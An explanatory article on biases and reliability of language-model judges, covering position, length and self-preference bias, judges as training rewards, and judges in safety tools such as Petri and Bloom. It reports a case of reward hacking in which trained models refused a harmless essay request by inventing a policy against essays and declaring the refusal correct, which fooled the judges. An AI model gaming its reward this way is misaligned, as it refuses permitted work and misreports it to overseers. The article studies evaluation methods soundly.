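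Other recent tests found strong position bias in some models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the summary shown second in both orders on 794 pairs, and the one shown first in both orders on only one pair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, with 68 pairs and 38 pairs respectively. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 science news articles. When the judges had to choose a winner, between 24% and 53% of their verdicts changed with the order. In seven of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, they favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article from before the summaries to after them can reverse the bias.

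Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers does not eliminate position bias. The MT-Bench prompt includes this instruction, yet GPT-4 still changed its verdict on 35% of pairs of very similar answers when their order was swapped. Changing the task helps more. When Zarei and colleagues allowed an "equal" verdict and had the judge reflect on each criterion before choosing, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%.

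A fixed rubric also helps, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, which introduces a test called SAGE. Thirteen judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, seeing all 15 pairs in both orders. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy version and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard one. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. Having the judge write a rubric once per question and use it for every pair reduced such changes by 16.1% and contradictions in the overall ranking, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, by 11.0%.

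**Examples.** In the MT-Bench study, examples made the judges more consistent, but GPT-3.5 went from favoring the first answer to favoring the second. An uneven mix of verdicts among the examples can add another bias.

**Fine-tuning.** SAGE also compared six fine-tuned judges with their base models. The table shows the share of hard pairs on which the verdict changed with the order of the answers.

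| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7% | 49.0% (M-Prometheus), 75.7% (JudgeLRM) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | 52.8% (M-Prometheus), 64.3% (JudgeLRM) |
| Mistral 7B | 76.5% | 59.2% (Prometheus 2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 44.0% (Skywork-Critic) |

Five of the six judges improved, but even the best of them was less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fine-tuning a judge for one purpose also doesn't guarantee consistency in another. SpeechJudge, a model fine-tuned to rate how natural speech sounds, had the largest position bias of the judges in *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026). Its accuracy differed by 29.4 points depending on whether the correct recording came first or second. Rewarding a judge only when it is right in both orders targets the problem more directly, though the J1 judges trained this way still changed some verdicts when the order was swapped.

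### What averaging both orders removes

Order-swapping means grading each pair of answers in both orders and combining the results. To see what it corrects, suppose four effects add up to a judge's preference between answers A and B. A gains 0.5 points for being better. B gains 0.8 for being longer and 0.3 because the judge model wrote it. Whichever answer comes first gains 1.0.

| | Quality | Length | Self-preference | Position | Total | Verdict |
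|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +0.4 | A |
| B first | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −1.6 | B |
| Average | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | B |

The position effect changes sign when the answers swap places, so it cancels in the average if coming first raises both answers' scores equally. The effects of length and authorship stay with each answer, so they remain in the average, which here favours the worse answer. Without those two effects, the totals would be +1.5 and −0.5, and the average of +0.5 would correctly favour A.

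Averaging probabilities also identifies the right favourite in this model but understates how strongly the judge prefers it. If a quality gap of 0.5 gives A a 62% chance of winning without position bias, a position effect of 4 changes that to 98.9% when A is first and 2.9% when it is second, which average only 51%. *OSCAR* (2026) shows that ignoring position in this way can make a judge seem almost unable to tell answers apart. The paper corrects for this by estimating the position effect as a separate term in a logistic model.

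Many programs keep only the verdict from each order and record a tie if the two verdicts differ. This rule can raise or lower measured accuracy, depending on the test. The table shows Soumik's measurements of agreement with the correct labels.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
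| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

About 24% of the MT-Bench labels are ties, so a tie produced by order-swapping can correct a mistake. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie is always wrong there, and the tie rule can introduce errors but never correct them. Soumik recommends against order-swapping on datasets like this, but the tie rule explains the loss. A team that needs a winner can instead average the judge's scores or probabilities across the two orders.

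A team that needs only the overall win rate between two models can show the grader each pair of outputs once, in a random order. This takes half as many grading calls as showing each pair in both orders, and the position effect balances out across many pairs, though individual verdicts remain unreliable.

Position can also affect pointwise grading, through the order in which the rubric lists the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compares ten gradings that rotate this order with ten that keep the usual order. Rotation, which balances the positions by design, detectably improved the correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 cases. The other four were inconclusive.

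### Length and formatting

Soumik measured length bias on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. A positive score means the judge preferred the longer version. The combined method uses a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, and presents the answers in both orders.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
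| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

With the combined method, four of the five judges favoured longer answers more than before, and the average length-bias score rose from 0.18 to 0.33. Most of the individual changes are uncertain because the sample is small, but there is no sign that the method reduced length bias overall. The method still raised agreement with people on MT-Bench, from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge can therefore agree with people more often while becoming more biased towards length. Order-swapping alone changed length bias by at most 0.16 and did not consistently reduce it.

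The judges did not prefer longer answers regardless of content. Under the plain prompt, they chose a complete answer over a truncated version of it 88% to 100% of the time.

Four of the five judges also clearly preferred text with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose. Their bias scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, while GPT-4o scored only 0.10. For Claude and the two Gemini models, formatting had a much larger effect than length. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the formatting bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

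There is little direct evidence on whether few-shot examples reduce length bias. An example that pairs a correct short answer with a wrong long one seems worth trying, since examples in which every good answer is long could teach the grader to prefer long answers. Fine-tuning data could include the same contrast, but the published FairJudge results do not show whether such training reduces length bias.

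Controlling the length of the answers can reduce length bias without relying on the judge to ignore length. Zarei and colleagues had a program count the words in each summary and prompt the model that wrote it to revise it until it was close to 10% of the article's length. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs before the revisions and 57% after them, when the average difference in length between winner and loser was about one word. Some of the original preference for longer summaries may have been justified, because a longer summary can cover more of the article. The method suits only tasks where a length limit is reasonable.

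### Self-preference bias

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Ye and colleagues therefore compared the score a model gave its own answers with the scores other models gave them. Qwen2 scored its own answers 7.64 and the other models scored them 6.58, a difference of 16%. But this comparison can't separate self-preference from leniency, because a generally lenient judge would show the same gap.

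Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of similar quality. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored answers by 20 models to 100 questions, and the study kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with the others' in both orders. The bias score is:

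bias = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer in both orders − the same share for an answer by another model

LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its bias was +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, at −0.229 (19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%). Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models' answers.

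These preferences held in both orders, so order-swapping cannot remove them. They don't necessarily mean that a model recognises its own writing, because a judge that prefers lists and also writes them will still have a positive bias score. The baseline doesn't correct for this, since it counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions and any style preference averages out.

Written reminders seem to do little to reduce self-preference. The warning that Barzdukas and colleagues tested corrected none of Llama 3.1 8B's unjustified preferences for its own summaries. Fine-tuning corrected about half of them and reversed only 8% of the judge's correct verdicts for the other model's summary. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), instructions to be "neutral and unbiased" partly reduced models' bias toward options associated with themselves in one of six experiments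 and had no effect in the rest.

Judging one criterion at a time worked better. Yang and colleagues had judges with a large bias choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Little research has tested whether few-shot examples help. The simplest precaution, which Ye and colleagues recommend, is to use a judge that did not write any of the answers.

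### Consistent verdicts and correct verdicts

If a judge prefers answer A in one order and answer B in the other, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. So if the preference changes for 25% of pairs, at least 12.5% of all verdicts across both orders are wrong. But even if it never changes, any number of verdicts could be wrong, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would be consistent in both orders.

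More consistent judges are often more accurate. Across SAGE's thirteen judges, the share of verdicts that changed with answer order correlated at 0.80 with the error rate on LLMBar and 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2. This may be partly because stronger models do better on both consistency and accuracy.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found a weaker link between consistency and accuracy. They had six small judges rank school texts by readability and student essays by quality, then compared the rankings with human ones. Overall consistency correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.56, which was not statistically significant, but consistency on pairs that people rated far apart correlated at 0.90. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the school-text pairs, while GPT-5.4 nano kept 78%, yet their rankings matched the human one about equally well (0.68 and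 0.69). Gemma kept its verdict on only 9% of the closest quarter of these pairs but on 46% of the quarter that people rated farthest apart. Brocai and Becker argue that its verdicts on the distant pairs were enough to recover the ranking, since errors on close pairs do little harm. SAGE used its easy pairs for the comparison with LLMBar, which may help explain its stronger correlation.

On SAGE, human verdicts on the two orders also disagreed, for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Different people graded the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people and are not directly comparable with those for a single model.

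Repeating the same prompt is an even weaker test of accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), GPT-2, a very small early model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people and two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and each judge model scored every answer three times.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores identical | 97.3% | 92.3% |
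| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from the human score | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Average size of the error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |

Llama repeated its own scores more reliably but matched human scores less well. The human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among them cannot explain the judges' poor results. Answer length cannot explain them either, since controlling for it changed the judges' correlations by less than 0.03. The two judges agreed with each other more (0.53) than with people, so using one to check the other would have been misleading. Subtracting 23 points from Llama's scores would correct its average leniency but leave its correlation with people at 0.275.

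## Steered judges as a source of training rewards and safety scores

Developers use a judge's verdicts in two ways that matter for safety. They train the model that wrote the answers on the verdicts, as rewards or preference labels, and they use the verdicts as safety test scores, which can influence whether they release the model. Some judging errors do little harm in training but badly distort a safety score, while others do serious harm in training but barely affect the score.

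Training on a model's verdicts grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to produce answers with a high predicted reward. In 2022 Anthropic replaced some of the human choices with a language model's in a method called Constitutional AI. A model first criticized and rewrote its own answers according to a list of written principles, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewrites. A model then applied one of the principles to choose the less harmful of two answers, and the reward model learned from those choices. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Training on a model's choices became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The principles served as criteria in the judge's prompt, so the method already used written instructions to steer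 a judge.

### From an answer to a changed model

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a judge's verdicts directly as rewards, without a separate reward model. For medical questions, the training loop works like this:

1. GPT-4o reads a question and a reference answer and writes a rubric. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training, Qwen2.5 7B, writes 16 answers to the question.
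3. The judge, GPT-4o mini, checks each answer against each criterion. The program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight.
4. GRPO, the algorithm described earlier for training judges, makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one pitfall (0.9), for a total of 5.3. An answer that prescribes all 780 units might meet one essential criterion, one important criterion and the optional one, for a reward of 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38. An answer that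 recommends 150 units and misses only the optional criterion gets 5.0 / 5.3 = 0.94.

Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.94, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.38. Their mean is 0.63 and their standard deviation is 0.20, so their advantages are about 1.55, −0.15, −0.15 and −1.25. If a lenient judge added 0.05 to every reward, the mean would also rise by 0.05 and the advantages would stay the same. But if leniency makes the judge pass every criterion in every answer, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from them.

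Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, and it does not require hand-chosen weights.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a developer trains on preference labels, coded as +1 when the label favours answer A and −1 when it favours B. Let m be the average of the correct labels. If a random fraction e of them flips, the average becomes:

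(1 − e) × m + e × (−m) = (1 − 2e) × m

For example, if 80% of correct labels favour A, then m = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. With e = 20%, the average shrinks to 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36, so 68% of the labels still favour A. The labels will still favour A on average as long as e is below one half. At e = 20%, however, the developer needs about 3.8 times as many labels to establish this preference with the same confidence.

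The calculation assumes that the flips have nothing to do with what the answers contain. A bonus for length breaks that assumption. Say a judge adds half a point for every 100 words:

| | 200-word answer | 500-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Length bonus | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Judge's score | 8.0 | 8.5 |

The judge prefers the worse answer, and more labels only make that wrong preference more certain. Training can then make the problem worse. In this example, 100 extra words lower quality by a third of a point but add a bonus of half a point, so the reward keeps rising as the answers get longer and worse.

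A bonus of 0.2 points per 100 words would leave the short answer ahead, by 7.4 to 7.0. But if two answers were equally good, even this smaller bonus would always put the longer one ahead. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can therefore understate the harm, because training moves the model toward whatever answers the bias rewards. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this risk in training on factual questions, where a weak judge may accept very long wrong answers.

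### How much rubrics help

Gunjal and colleagues compared several kinds of reward by training on 3,500 conversations from HealthBench and testing on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
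| Rubric by people | 34.8% |

The best rubric beat the plain score by 12 points, but giving the judge a reference answer without any rubric added 7.8 points, so much of the benefit seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains. The difference between the last two rows is probably too small to matter, since the set-up in the 35.9% row seems to be repeated in another of the study's comparisons, where it scored 37.2%.

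The trained model scored 37.2% with or without the pitfall criteria. Their wording may be one reason. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting one adds to the reward. But the published bicarbonate rubric describes the fault itself, an answer that "does not mention the risks" of rapid correction. A judge that applied this wording literally would reward an answer for leaving out the warning.

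GPT-4o mini also graded the trained models, so some of the improvement may come from the models learning what GPT-4o mini rewards. A similar comparison on science questions eases this concern somewhat. Training with rubrics gave up to 7% higher accuracy, in relative terms, than training with plain scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small blind test comparing a model before and after this kind of training. In 50.7% of cases, a majority of the non-expert human raters preferred the trained model, and in 8.7% a majority preferred the original. Four model judges preferred the trained model in 57% to 62% of cases.

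### When less accurate verdicts train a better model

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how a judge gives its verdicts and tested the models trained on them. They trained two Qwen models with under 2 billion parameters, using rubric rewards from either Qwen2.5 3B or gpt-oss-20b. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the trained models on four medical and scientific test sets.

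With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, training on 0-to-10 ratings of each criterion produced a better model than training on true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight cases, by about 1 point out of 100 on average. Yet the judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts when measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. The ratings probably produced better models because they reduced ties, which they did in every combination tested. If six of eight answers get the same reward, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, and training cannot favour either answer in those pairs.

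Zhang and colleagues also changed the order of the verdict and the written explanation. With Qwen2.5 3B as the judge, the trained models scored 1.8 points higher on average when the judge gave its verdict first than when it explained first. With gpt-oss-20b the order made almost no difference, perhaps because this model reasons before it writes anything. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's faulty explanation can lead it to a wrong verdict.

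That cannot account for all the differences. With verdict-first judging, models trained with an explanation scored 0.6 points higher on average than models trained without one, even though an explanation written after the verdict cannot change it. Chance or the wording of the prompt may therefore account for some of the other differences too.

### Prompted and fine-tuned judges as the source of reward

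Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared rewards from prompted and fine-tuned judges. They treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as the truth and fine-tuned Qwen3 judges to reproduce them. They then trained three other models on the judges' scores and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results. Rewards from an ordinary Qwen3 model, prompted to reason but not fine-tuned, improved the trained models very little. The fine-tuned judges had much larger effects, both good and bad:

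| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (alpha) | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rise, then collapse |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Rise, then collapse |
| 4B, reasoning, RL only | 0.85 | Rise, then collapse |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then RL | 0.86 | Become very high |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then RL | 0.89 | Become very high |

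In the first three rows, the training judge's scores kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit faults in the reward instead of improving. Agreement measured before training did not predict it. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to a collapse, and the two 4B judges had almost the same agreement but opposite results. Agreement was measured on ordinary answers, but training produced kinds of answers the judges had never seen.

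The very high scores in the last two rows were also misleading. One trained model refused to write a 350-word essay on habits for success. It invented a policy that forbids essays, added a line marking the end of its response, and then wrote that the response had correctly refused the task. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave this output a 9, the highest score. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy in all of the roughly 100 outputs they read.

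Liu and colleagues added rules aimed at this trick to gpt-oss-120b's prompt, but the model still failed to detect it. The trick also worked with a different judge and format. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%.

The experiment therefore does not show that fine-tuned judges provide better training rewards than prompted ones. Fine-tuning brought the judge closer to gpt-oss-120b, and training then produced answers that exploited a weakness both models shared. People reading a sample of outputs throughout training would have noticed the problem, because the refusals are obvious.

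### Judges related to the model they grade

A judge may also favour a student model trained on text that the judge or a related model generated. The judge may be rewarding the style that the student learned from that text. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found a clear bias in each judge toward its own student. The bias was stronger for smaller students and harder to detect on subjective questions.

The usual precaution against self-preference, choosing a judge that did not write the answers, does not prevent this, and neither does swapping the order of the answers. A team can instead compare judges from different developers. Suppose student A beats student B in 60% of cases when A's teacher judges and in 45% when B's teacher does. The 15-point gap shows that the two judges' preferences differ, but the team would need a third judge or human labels to find out which student is better.

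### Optimizing against a lenient or a strict judge

A model's answers can adapt to a judge even when the model's weights stay fixed. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* tested this in April 2026 on questions from Swiss law exams. A search rewrote the prompts of four answering models over six rounds, using feedback from either Qwen3 32B, the more lenient judge, or DeepSeek-V3, the stricter one. Both judges then scored answers to 2,541 new questions.

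The table gives the gain over the original prompt in points out of 100, averaged over the four models.

| Feedback during the search | Scored by DeepSeek-V3 (strict) | Scored by Qwen3 32B (lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| From DeepSeek-V3 | +4.2 | +3.1 |
| From Qwen3 32B | +6.7 | +5.7 |

Prompts optimized for the lenient judge gained 6.7 points under the strict one, while prompts optimized for the strict judge gained 3.1 points under the lenient one. The direction was the same for all four models. The study attributes this to the judges' feedback. The lenient judge's feedback was mostly about missing content, so it led to general advice on structuring an answer. Feedback from the strict judge was about content that should have been left out, and it produced narrow prohibitions, some of which named particular articles of law.

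But the lenient judge's prompts also did better under both judges, in seven of the eight comparisons, so they may have been better prompts. The two judges differ in more than leniency, and each search ran only once. A cleaner test would use one model as both judges, with strict and lenient versions of the same instructions.

It is also unclear how much the legal answers improved. The researchers reviewed the ten answers with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible, but all ten were longer than the originals. Both judges may reward length, so success with the second judge shows that the prompt did not exploit a quirk of the first, but it does not show that people would prefer the answers.

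### How safety tests instruct and check their judges

Safety testers use judges to read far more conversations than people could. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which an auditor model plays the user and simulates software tools to try to provoke bad behaviour from the model being tested. A judge then scores the transcripts and picks out the most worrying ones for people to read. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it too. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops it.

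Petri's *Scorer* documentation lists 36 default qualities, each with a short description and a scale from 1 to 10. For example, deception means that the tested model "intentionally deceives its user at its own initiative". The judge also explains its scores and quotes the passages behind them, which makes the scores easier to check. The documentation advises users who write their own criteria to compare a sample of scores with their own reading, because a judge may interpret the criteria differently.

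The release announcements report no measure of agreement between Petri's judge and people. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), three judges from different developers scored 362 transcripts for each tested model. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of any one judge's bias, but not of a bias they all share. The announcement says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on which scenarios the testers chose.

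*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. The judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a transcript that scores 7 or more usually counts as showing the behaviour. The judge can receive information that the test is meant to hide from an ordinary observer, such as the secret task given to the tested model in sabotage tests.

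Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.1's correlation is about 0.74 to 0.93. The researchers had also refined the judge's prompt using these two models' mistakes, which probably favoured them over the other nine.

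Rank correlation stays the same if a judge scores every output too high or too low by the same amount, but such a shift would change the reported failure rate. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1 and people agreed most at the two ends of the scale. In another test, they instructed models to show one of ten odd behaviours and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom's scores separated the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model actually promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

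Other safety tests report more direct comparisons with people:

- In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which looks for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, the judge agreed with human labels 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (0.76). The sample of 90 answers is too small to tell these figures apart.
- *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models help with research misconduct. Two judges agreed on 96.3% of verdicts, while pairs of people agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of an audited sample. Agreement between judges can therefore make the task look more clear-cut than people find it. Agreement was lowest when the prompt concealed the misconduct.
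- In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o and human raters agreed on 98.2% of safe labels, but GPT-4o applied a significantly stricter standard for calling an answer unsafe. A failure rate based on its verdicts would probably be too high by the raters' standard.

### One model, three failure rates

A published Bloom result shows how much the threshold can matter. In a test with 50 transcripts, 60% scored 1 to 3 and 24% scored 7 to 9, so the reported failure rate is 24%, or 12 transcripts. The exact scores are unpublished, but suppose four transcripts scored 6 and five scored 7. The table shows what would happen if a change to the judge's prompt moved every score by one point.

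| Judge | Transcripts scoring 7 or more | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One point milder | 7 of 50 | 14% |
| Original | 12 of 50 | 24% |
| One point harsher | 16 of 50 | 32% |

The tested model behaved identically in all three cases. The same shift would do no harm in GRPO training with these scores as rewards, because GRPO subtracts the average, which removes the shift. In a safety report that compares a new model with last year's, a change in the judge can look like a change in the model. Petri's *Customize judge* guide therefore tells users to keep the scoring criteria fixed when they compare runs. If the judge has to change, rescoring the old transcripts with the new judge makes the scores comparable again.

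False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations and the judge catches 90% of those cases. If the judge has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the equation from Lee and colleagues gives a reported failure rate of 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.8%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the reported rate is 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the flagged conversations are harmless. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce false alarms but miss more real failures, which is worse if a single missed case could be dangerous. People can instead check every flagged conversation, along with a random sample of the others to estimate how many failures the judge misses.

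Using the same judge to compare two models is fair only if it makes the same errors on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends publishing the judge's error rates and, for comparisons, how much its accuracy differs between the models. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) proposes a statistical framework that estimates judges' biases along with the quantity researchers want to measure. In a simple version, each score depends on the tested model, the judge and the combination of the two. The judge term captures general strictness, which cancels out when the same judge scores both models. The combination term captures any extra strictness or leniency toward one model, which remains in the comparison and can reverse the models' ranking.
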